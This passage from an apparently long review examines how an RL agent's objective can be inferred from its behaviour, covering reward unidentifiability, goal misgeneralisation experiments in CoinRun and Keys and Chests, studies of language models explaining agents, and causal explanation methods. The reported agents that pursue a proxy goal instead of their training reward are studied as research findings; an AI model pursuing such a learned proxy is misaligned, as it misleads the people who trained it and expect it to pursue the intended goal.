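which is exactly what it was before. The reward for the door has vanished, and the agent earns its money from the key and pays for carrying it. Even removing the door would not expose the difference: the agent would carry the key for ever, the charges would use up the 8.1 it gained, and going east would be worth 0. One can argue about whether this is a new objective or the old one in different bookkeeping, since the door is still what stops the charges. But "it is paid for the key" and "it is paid for the door" are different sentences, and at this discount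 factor no change to the maze would tell them apart.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its objective either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with action values based on the potential function behind those rewards. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically.

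The probabilities of an agent's actions seem more informative, because they could show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analysed agents that get a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices varied. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Choose any function v at all, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then the reward

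$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

makes π the optimal policy and v its value function. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so one number per state is missing.

If v is zero everywhere, all states are equally good to be in, and only the immediate reward λ log π(a|s) separates the actions. Every policy of this kind can therefore be explained by an agent that cares only about the present step. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. Even a complete policy does not determine whether the agent pursues immediate or later rewards.

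Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared what other kinds of data leave open. They assumed a finite environment, unlimited data, and an agent or judge that behaves exactly as the model of it requires. These are some of their results:

| What the researcher knows | What can still vary in the reward |
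|---|---|
| Exact action values | How an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes, if the average stays the same |
| Whole policy of an agent that favours better actions according to a known formula | The same, plus shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Runs of an optimal agent | The same in visited states, and much more in states it never visits |
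| Comparisons between all possible pieces of runs, by a judge whose errors follow a known formula | Only rewards for impossible moves |

Skalse and colleagues point out that much of this ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, since any of the candidate rewards will produce one. The ambiguity matters more for explanation, because a user who reads that the agent's objective is to reach the door will expect it to behave differently when the door is gone.

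Such predictions can fail even when the data are exact action values. If an action always had the same result, the data cannot show what reward a different result would have brought. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly could assign any value to actions whose consequences have changed.

### When the agent may be irrational

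All these results assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or badly in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. The researcher sees only the policy and has to infer both.

If nothing is assumed about the planner, which turns a reward into a policy, any reward can fit any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. The usual remedy, preferring simple hypotheses, does not rule out such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and found that several unhelpful pairs are about as short as any pair that fits the policy. One combines zero reward with a planner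 that ignores it. Another combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, so the agent goes east at a junction because it is rewarded for going east there.

Reversing both the agent's objective and how it acts on that objective also produces the same actions. An agent that competently seeks the door has the same policy as one that hates the door and always does the opposite of what would serve its objective. The second description is hardly any longer than the first, so we cannot tell even whether the agent wants to reach the door or avoid it by choosing the simpler description.

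The claim that sensible pairs are more complex than the degenerate ones is less secure than the rest of this argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture and support it by pointing to the messiness of human bias, because their paper is about inferring human preferences. A maze agent with one reward and a standard training algorithm might have a fairly simple sensible description. Inferring its objective would still require an assumption about how competently it pursues its objectives, and that assumption cannot come from the record of its actions.

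### Knowing the reward used in training

An agent's objective can differ from the reward used to train it, so an engineer can't establish the objective just by reading the reward in the training code.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than its training reward. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels and became good at reaching the coin. When the researchers then put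 the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

On the training levels, the explanation "it moved right to get the coin" would have fitted almost every step, and the reward function would have appeared to confirm it. More recordings from those levels would not have shown that it was wrong, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

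Another of their experiments produced an agent similar to the key agent. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed which keys it was carrying.

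They also found that an agent's value estimates can be a poor guide to its objective. One component of the CoinRun agent's network chose actions, and another estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Someone relying on the value estimates would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall, but its actions fit "move right" better.

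Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more randomisation improved it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. In a 2023 paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, an agent trained with the coin always on the right, then continued to learn on the altered levels without any information about reward. It reportedly generalised to the coin.

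These remedies can prevent the failure by changing what an agent learns, but they don't help an engineer work out what a given agent has learned. An agent that chases coins and one that runs right still look the same in any level where the coin is on the right, and the engineer can't tell from the training reward which one they have.

### What varied environments reveal

Langosco and colleagues could find out what their agent was doing because they changed its environment by moving the coin and opening the wall. The best reply to the pessimistic results above is that an agent's objective may be easy to infer from several environments even when it is impossible to infer from one.

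Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring a reward from behaviour. Representational ambiguity, which they regard as superficial, comes from differences that would never affect behaviour, such as a change of scale. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments. A researcher who can freely choose environments and watch the agent in each can remove experimental ambiguity. Identifying a reward on d states to within ε then takes a number of environments that grows only as log(d/ε), so halving the permitted error adds only a constant number. For researchers with a restricted choice of environments and few demonstrations, Amin and Singh give a method that picks each new environment to rule out as many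 of the remaining rewards as possible.

In the maze, a researcher can estimate the door's value from a few of the agent's choices. Suppose the researcher already knows that the key is worth nothing in itself and that the discount factor is 0.9. If the door is worth d coins and opens on the nth action, an optimal agent goes east when d × 0.9^(n−1) is more than 1. The researcher can therefore move the door further away until the agent goes west for the coin instead. If the door is worth 10 coins, the agent goes east when the door opens on the 22nd action and west when it opens on the 23rd. These two observations place the door's value between 9.1 and 10.2 coins. By testing the middle of the remaining range each time, the researcher could find the turning point among 64 possible distances in six mazes.

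The method needs an agent that is close to optimal in every new maze and whose reward stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies here, because an agent that goes the wrong way in an unfamiliar maze may be lost rather than pursuing a different objective. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these cases in a small grid world by comparing how well two hypotheses explain a run: that the agent seeks a goal but sometimes makes mistakes, or that it has a fixed set of reactions and no goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for a simulated agent heading for the place where its goal used to be, and 0.067 for one that had lost its way. The calculation works only because the grid is small enough to list every possible goal, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

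Changing the discount factor can also remove ambiguity about the reward. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. For the agents they study, the whole policy under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The shaped reward from earlier shows why a second discount factor helps. It gives 9 for the key, −1 for each of two steps, and 0 for the door. At a discount factor of 0.5, going east is worth 9 × 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 4.125 under the shaped reward, so the agent goes east. Under the original reward, going east is worth only 0.625, so the agent takes the coin.

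For an engineer with a trained agent, though, a second discount factor usually means training a second agent, which may learn a different objective from the same reward, as the CoinRun result suggests. Changing the environment is more useful. Unlike someone studying people, the engineer can use a simulator to put the same agent, with its weights frozen, into as many altered mazes as the budget allows.

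Some agents also accept instructions, which makes another kind of test possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal along with the history of states and actions so far. A goal may consist of up to n sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this size, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent contains a model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the estimate P̂ that they extract from the policy satisfies

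$$\big|\hat{P} - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. The extraction method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. Its next action shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices yields the estimate. The proof requires an environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed rules and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result, as its title indicates, to less restrictive conditions.

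Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still recovered a good model of the environment from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average over long goals.

The procedure takes the goal as one of its inputs and recovers knowledge of the environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the policy and the environment and looks for the goal. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows that the policy contains a model of the environment, not that the agent uses it to plan. Someone explaining the agent's actions could use such a model to trace where a step east leads, but would have to get the objective from elsewhere.

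If an agent takes instructions, the instruction is one source of evidence about its objective, but a description of the maze and the move leaves it out. An engineer could add the instruction to the prompt, along with figures on how often the agent completes instructions of that kind. The agent at the junction takes no instructions, so the engineer would have to suspect that the door mattered and then run the agent again in a maze without it.

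## What language models assume when the record does not settle the reason

An engineer who skips that second run and asks a language model anyway will still get an answer, but for the steps that the door agent and the key agent share, it can only reflect the model's default guess. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{door}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{key}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{door})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{key})}\times\frac{P(\text{door})}{P(\text{key})}$$

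The left side is the odds that the agent wants the door rather than the key, given the record. The first fraction on the right compares how likely each agent was to produce that record, and the last fraction is the odds before seeing the record. Both agents always take the shared steps, so the first fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A reader who believes door agents are nine times as common as key agents should therefore still put the odds at nine to one after seeing the record.

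Researchers can test which objective a language model assumes by default. They choose an agent whose objective they know, give the model a record from that agent that fits two objectives, and check which one appears in the explanation.

### Agents whose aims the researchers wrote

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (not the *CausalXRL* group) ran an experiment of this kind in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide a victim, and a medic rescues victims. Neither knows what a room contains until one of them has visited it.

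Each agent follows one of three behaviours. Under Rescue, it deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them. Under Search, it explores every room before dealing with either. Under Fixed, it walks a set route and ignores everything. The researchers wrote these rules by hand, so they knew what each agent was trying to do at every step. However, none of the agents learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, and a trained agent may not have such a clear aim.

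GPT-4 explained the agents' actions from three kinds of prompt. The bare prompt contains the current state and the action. The samples prompt adds other states and the actions the agent took in them. The path prompt, the researchers' own method, replaces the full state with a path through a decision tree that imitates the agent.

To train the tree, they used DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). DAgger addresses a weakness of plain copying. An imitator that has seen only the states its expert visits may make one mistake, land in a state it has never seen, and keep making mistakes. If it errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a run of 100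 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes.

DAgger's loop works like this:

1. Run the expert (here, the agent), record its states and actions, and train an imitator on them.
2. Run the imitator and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new imitator on all of it, and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the imitator that does best on a validation test.

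The extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant. The term ε is the lowest average error that any single imitator of this type could achieve on the states collected in the loop, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the first term in the example is 0.1 instead of 10.

In step 3 of Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent has to choose an action in states that it did not reach by itself, so a log of its past behaviour is not enough. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the method as needing only observed states and actions.

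### What a path adds to the prompt

A whole decision tree is often too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with at most 15 levels had about 1,800 internal nodes for each agent. The path to a single action is much shorter because it contains only the yes-or-no tests that lead from the top of the tree to that action. A template turns each test into a sentence such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble". One of the paths that Zhang and colleagues print has 32 such sentences.

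The path helps because the tree summarises how the agent acts in many other states. Suppose an engineer walks east, towards both a pile of rubble and an unexplored room. The step fits Search and Rescue equally well, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds between them unchanged. The path can change those odds, because a Search engineer's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while a Rescue engineer's path mostly tests for rubble.

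The decision tree is only a surrogate, so the agent may use different tests to choose its actions. The researchers acknowledge that a decision tree does not explicitly model causality, but they tell GPT-4 in the prompt that the listed features are "directly related to why the agent chose its action". If GPT-4 follows the prompt, its explanation presents the tree's tests as the agent's reasons.

The trees also made mistakes. They agreed with the agents on 83% to 100% of actions in search and rescue, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a small grid world. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent disagree. This avoids explaining an action the agent never took, but it leaves about 17% of the Search engineer's actions unexplained, and those may well be the harder ones.

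### Which objective GPT-4 named

A human expert checked the explanations for 20 states in each condition, 10 for the medic and 10 for the engineer. In a short-term state, the agent will reach a room, a victim or some rubble on the next step. In a long-term state, it is on its way to one of these but needs more than one step to get there. In an ambiguous state, Search and Rescue lead to the same action now but different actions on the next step.

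Each cell gives the percentage of explanations that correctly identified the strategy (such as searching), the category of goal (such as an unexplored room) and the specific goal (which room), in that order:

| Behaviour | Prompt | Long-term | Short-term | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Path | 70 / 75 / 75 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 90 / 85 / 85 |
| Rescue | Samples | 75 / 80 / 75 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 60 / 75 / 75 |
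| Rescue | Bare | 25 / 25 / 25 | 90 / 95 / 95 | 70 / 75 / 75 |
| Search | Path | 90 / 75 / 25 | 100 / 100 / 70 | 90 / 80 / 35 |
| Search | Samples | 40 / 5 / 5 | 70 / 95 / 95 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Search | Bare | 20 / 30 / 15 | 40 / 90 / 90 | 0 / 5 / 0 |

In the ambiguous states, when the agent was searching, GPT-4 did not identify the right strategy in any of 20 explanations with either the bare prompt or the samples prompt. When the agent was rescuing, it identified the strategy 70% of the time with the bare prompt and 60% with the samples prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 tends to assume an agent is rescuing when it is given a rescue task and an action that fits. When the prompt included the path, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time for both behaviours.

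Their table doesn't support their further claim that the path prompt was more accurate on strategy, category and goal everywhere except in long-term Rescue states. In short-term Search states, the path prompt identified the specific goal 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the samples prompt and 90% for the bare one. With 20 explanations per cell, the gap between the path and samples prompts is five explanations, so it may be chance, but it goes against the claim. Of the 18 comparisons in the table, the path prompt was outright the most accurate in 14, tied in one and was less accurate in three.

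The drop from category to goal matters more for long-term objectives. In long-term Search states, GPT-4 with a path could usually tell that the agent was heading for an unexplored room (75%) but rarely which one (25%). The expert scoring this measure could look at the agent's later actions, which GPT-4 couldn't see. The other prompts probably scored high in short-term states because the agent reaches its goal on that very step, so naming the room it is about to enter is often enough.

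A path also describes only the agent's current choice. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to use each explanation to predict the agent's next action. In short-term Rescue states, GPT-4 predicted correctly only 40% of the time with the path prompt, compared with 75% with samples and 65% with the bare prompt. They explain that the agent completes its goal with the current action in these states, so the path rarely contains anything about what comes next.

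A correct prediction is weak evidence of a correct explanation, as the results for agents on a fixed route show. When given samples, GPT-4 predicted the next move 65% of the time because it detected that the agent kept going north and south. It identified the fixed route as the strategy in 5% of cases and never identified the intent behind the next move. When given a path, it identified the strategy in 80% of cases but predicted the next move only 40% of the time.

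### Was the assumption GPT-4's own?

The three prompts differ in more than the path. As printed, only the path prompt for search and rescue includes a warning that the agent may not be making optimal decisions. This could account for some of the difference on the fixed route, where the right answer is that the agent has no sensible goal. The path is also written in words, while the other prompts represent each room as a row of ones and zeros to save space.

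Zhang and colleagues included a worked example of each behaviour in the prompts, written by a human expert who did not know which behaviour the agent was following. In the example they label Search for the bare and samples prompts, an engineer moves north while three rooms are still unexplored. The expert wrote that it was probably moving towards the closest rubble. If the label is right, the expert made the same assumption as GPT-4, and the prompts then gave GPT-4 that assumption as a model answer.

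The printed Search example for the path prompt also gives rubble as the reason, so that reason's presence in the examples can't explain why the path prompt did better. But it makes it harder to tell how much of the bias towards Rescue came from GPT-4's original training. When the researchers changed the format of the path prompts in two ways, an automatic ranking of the explanations barely changed, but they didn't change the content of the examples in that test.

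The model is also old. The same accuracy table had already appeared in *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), with Search and Rescue called Explore and Exploit, so the figures describe the GPT-4 of 2023. A current model might do better with the samples, but with the bare prompt it could do better in an ambiguous state only by luck or by having a different default.

### What readers noticed

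Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better when the explanation came from the path prompt than when it came from samples, when a template wrote out the path's tests, or when they had no explanation.

The size of the improvement is unclear because the main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0 for the path prompt compared with no explanation, but the appendix gives 14.15 for that comparison and assigns the 4.0 to the template. The researchers found no significant difference between the path prompt and explanations by a human expert. That result is based on only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

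Accuracy had little effect on how much participants liked an explanation. They had no significant preference between path explanations and those written from samples, although the samples explanations were much less useful for prediction. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a samples explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more because it could have been right for some other agent. Zhang and colleagues describe people as "overly generous in accepting explanations".

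Participants also marked any statement they thought was false. Their marks were not significantly related to which statements were actually false (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors, but the study was too small to show this. The standard error they report gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.3 to 10.

Some errors in explanations are impossible to spot at the time. In an example from the instructions to participants, a medic moves west into a room with a victim, and the explanation is that the medic is attempting a rescue. That explanation is as plausible as any other until the medic walks past the victim.

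Zhang and colleagues say that such explanations are not guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision-making. They argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, just as people manage with a rough idea of what a pet or another person is thinking. Such an explanation is enough for predicting the agent in familiar situations, but an engineer who wants to know what the agent will do after the rooms change needs a more faithful one.

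### When the agent behaves oddly

Researchers who mark explanations by hand can have the same expectations. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, which tested whether language models can follow an agent's behaviour at all. They used about 2,000 queries from four classic control problems and three robot-arm tasks. Each prompt described the task and listed the agent's recent states, actions and rewards. The models were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, all now long outdated.

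Two of the questions were about actions: what the agent would do next, and which action had led from one state to another. The other two were about the environment: what state an action would lead to, and what state had come before it. In the hill-climbing task MountainCar, the models predicted actions better than guessing, which would be right one time in three. They did worse in tasks with more complicated states and actions. Lu and colleagues suggest that general knowledge of cars and hills helped in MountainCar. Describing the task also improved predictions, even though the numbers alone were in principle enough to make them.

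A longer history generally helped, but the larger Llama model became worse at predicting actions when the history got too long. The decline was more pronounced when models predicted states in MountainCar. The extra steps could only add information about the agent, so the declines came from how the models used the history.

Lu and colleagues then took 50 steps of MountainCar and asked the models whether a proposed next action was right. An automatic check compared each answer with what the agent had done, and a human reviewer independently judged whether the answer was correct.

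| Model | Human reviewer | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 65% |

When the agent acted illogically, as it sometimes did, the reviewer marked its action wrong and the automatic check marked it right. The two methods differ by only a few answers for each model, and the larger Llama model's difference is in the opposite direction, so the figures don't show that one method is generally stricter. Lu and colleagues take the similar ranking of the models as support for automatic marking, but the two methods measure different things. The reviewer judged what a sensible agent would do, and explanations are most useful when the agent acts otherwise.

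### Hiding the name of the task

A language model's expectations can also come from training text about a particular environment. Lunar Lander, for example, appears in many tutorials, and the causes of its crashes are well known. A model could write "it came down too fast and tipped over" while making little use of the data.

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested whether models do this. They trained agents on Lunar Lander and on Frozen Lake, an icy grid with holes, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. They collected 91 failures, 47 from Frozen Lake and 44 from Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 each explained every failure twice, once from a short prompt and once from a longer prompt that added the environment's documentation, which produced 546 explanations. GPT-5 scored them on six measures, including correctness, which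 it judged against a human-written explanation.

The documentation did not help overall. Explanations from short prompts scored better on every measure, mainly because they were more concise and followed the instructions more closely. Correctness changed less, and only Llama 3.2, the weakest of the three models, gave more correct explanations with the longer prompt.

For the memory test, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues removed every mention of Lunar Lander from the prompt and reversed how it represented the state. The three models then explained the same 44 failures again. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but stayed as helpful and coherent as before or improved slightly. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure, including correctness. The researchers consider these results consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memory of the environment, and with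 DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the recorded run.

Two things weaken that reading. First, the researchers acknowledge that the disguise was mild. Reversing the representation leaves the physics intact, so a model that has seen enough Lunar Lander data might still recognise it. Second, one would expect correctness to fall even if the models had made good use of the name, because knowing that the numbers describe a lander helps a reader interpret them. A model can therefore rely on the name and still base its explanation on the data.

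A sharper test would be one that a language model gets wrong if it relies on memory. Researchers could change the physics so that the left engine pushes the craft the opposite way, keep the familiar name, and check whether the model's explanation matches the run or the tutorials. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues also call for more radical changes to the environment, though they don't propose this one.

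The scoring is also open to doubt, because GPT-5 judged its own explanations along with those of the other two models, and models may favour their own text. This could distort the ranking of the three models. It is less of a problem for the memory test, because GPT-5 would presumably favour its own text with or without the disguise. One of the researchers read all the judged explanations and found the scores mostly reliable, but the team calls this a plausibility check because nobody else rated them. The researchers show the changes in correctness only as plots and describe the differences as relatively modest.

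The prompts also limited what a correct explanation could cover. For Lunar Lander, they contained at most the last 50 steps of a run, and for Frozen Lake only the last two states and the action between them. In the published example, the run lasts until step 501 and the prompt starts at step 452. By then the craft is close to the ground and tilted by 0.51 radians, or about 29 degrees. A model can explain how the tilt led to a crash, but the decisions that caused the tilt came before the prompt starts. If the reference explanation covers the same 50 steps, a correctness score doesn't measure whether the model can explain those earlier decisions.

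### Too little information, or poor use of it

An explanation can name the wrong reason because the record doesn't contain the right one, or because the language model overlooks it. The search-and-rescue results probably include both kinds of error. In an ambiguous state, the bare prompt fits Search and Rescue equally well, so GPT-4's 0% under Search and 70% under Rescue with that prompt reflect a default guess. The samples prompt contained more of the agent's behaviour, perhaps including an engineer that walked past rubble to reach an unexplored room, but GPT-4 still never identified the Search strategy. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many samples they used or how informative these were, so we can't tell how much GPT-4 overlooked.

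Better models should make fewer mistakes of the second kind. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, measured some of the knowledge an explainer needs. They used probabilistic model checking, a method that works through every state of a formally described environment and calculates, for example, the exact chance of reaching the goal from each state. They asked three language models questions with known answers, such as which action is best in a state, which of two states is safer, or whether a group of states contains a dead end, from which the goal cannot be reached.

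Across seven small environments, Qwen3.5, which reasons step by step before answering, scored 85%. Gemma 4 31B scored 70%, random answers 51%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%. But in the hardest cases of a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 chose an optimal action 25% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing at 30%. Each model answered each question once, and the three models differ in more than size, so the scores don't show why Qwen3.5 did better.

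Gross and Spieker present answering these questions correctly as a necessary condition for a faithful explanation. An explainer that ranks the coin above the door cannot explain why an agent walks away from the coin. But the correct answers describe the best possible behaviour in the environment, which the agent may not follow. The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the coin, and a model that can identify the best route to the door could be even more likely to describe this as a blunder.

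Another way to reduce such errors is to check the language model's first guess against data. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes how a grid world works, and the method refines the proposal using recorded and new runs. Compared with a single proposal, the full method raised the win rate from 8% to 83% in a world with lava and from 5% to 80% in one with four rooms. But in another world, refinement on new runs introduced a wrong rule in three cases that had started with an exact model, and only one had recovered an exact model by the end.

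Training can help too. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies language models whose expectations conflict with their evidence, in a setting where the researchers know both. Untrained models hedged between the two. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes moved them towards the evidence in the cases where it should outweigh their expectations.

All of this depends on having evidence that favors one explanation over another. A proposed rule about a grid world can be tested against the next run, but "It was on its way to the door" can't be tested against the steps that the door agent and the key agent share. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, an explainer that has to choose between them from those steps alone will be right at most half the time on average, however capable it is.

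A stronger model could say that such a record fits both objectives and could suggest a run without the door. That answer would presumably have counted as wrong under Zhang and colleagues' accuracy measures, because it does not identify the agent's strategy.

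## Causal accounts of what an action brings about

Removing the door from the maze and running the agent again is an intervention. With a causal model of the maze, an engineer can also calculate what such a change would do and trace how a step east leads to the key, the door and the reward. Some explanation methods use causal models, and newer ones use a language model to select which changes to try. Their explanations rest on more than one state and one action, but most describe an action's effects, which can be the same for two agents that chose the action for different reasons.

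### Interventions and counterfactuals at the junction

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables, such as the layout of a level or the roll of a die, get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that calculates it from other variables. The causal graph has an arrow to each endogenous variable from every variable used to calculate it.

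Suppose that only half of the mazes contain a key, and that the agent can see from the junction whether there is one. It goes east if there is a key and takes the coin if there isn't. Let U be 1 if the maze has a key, A be 1 if the agent goes east and 0 if it goes west, K be 1 if it gets the key, D be 1 if it opens the door, and G be its return:

$$A = U, \qquad K = A \times U, \qquad D = K, \qquad G = 6.561\,D + (1 - A)$$

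An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A = 1) for forcing the agent east in every maze, which replaces A = U with A = 1. Half of the mazes have a key, so the average return is 3.28. In the observed runs where the agent chose to go east, it always earned 6.561, because it goes east only when there is a key.

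For a counterfactual, take a single run in which the agent went west and took the coin. What would it have earned by going east? *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) sets out Pearl's three steps for answering such a question:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the exogenous variables from what happened. The agent went west, so U = 0.
2. **Action.** Make the change. Replace A = U with A = 1, and keep U = 0.
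3. **Prediction.** Work through the remaining equations. There is no key, so K = 0, D = 0 and G = 0.

Going east would have earned nothing in this maze. Someone who relied on the average of 3.28 would wrongly conclude that the agent should have passed up the coin.

Abduction can fail even after unlimited experiments. Suppose another maze has a red door and a blue door, both controlled by a hidden switch. Each door opens on half of the runs, and the agent can try only one door per run. If the switch opens both doors or neither, an agent that found the red door shut would have found the blue one shut too, but if it always opens exactly one, the blue door would have opened. No experiment on single doors can tell these mechanisms apart. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves more generally that experimental data almost always leave some counterfactual questions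 open. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also warns that the answers to such questions depend heavily on how a model represents chance.

A simulator can help because it can replay a run with the same random numbers. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual* calls this keeping "the same" die roll.

The equation A = U is the agent's policy, and whatever determines A is a cause of the decision. The other equations describe what follows from the action, and the links from A to G are causes in the environment. These equations also cover the agent's later behaviour, since the door opens only if the agent carries the key to it. Forcing the agent east deletes A = U, so the result doesn't depend on why the agent would have gone east. This is the right way to find out what an action leads to, but it removes the decision from the model. To study the decision, a researcher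 has to leave the policy in place, change something it might respond to, and see what the agent does.

### Tracing an action to its reward

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues adapted structural causal models to explain agents. In their action influence model, each arrow between variables is associated with an action, so a variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. Their main example was an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. They drew the arrows by hand and used regression to fit the equations to data recorded while the agent trained.

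To answer a "why" question, the program starts with the variable that the action directly affects and follows the arrows to the reward. A full chain could overwhelm the user, so the answer keeps only the first and last links. At the junction, the answer would be something like "It went east to get the key, because the goal is to open the door." The program can produce this long-horizon explanation by filling in a template.

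For a "why not" question, the program also works out the conditions that would favour the other action and reports how they differ from the present ones. A user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model calculates that barracks would be the better choice with three. The program therefore answers that the agent built the depot to increase their number, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

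The goal in these answers comes from the reward function, because Madumal and colleagues define the goal as the variables that lead directly to reward. The same definition would give the coin as the goal of the CoinRun agent, even though that agent ran past coins to the end of the level.

One study tested explanations of an agent's actions on 120 people in four equal groups. The first group saw explanations from a causal graph, and the second saw explanations from a more detailed graph. The third was told which variables an action was likely to increase, and the fourth got no explanations. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

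| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Variables the action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

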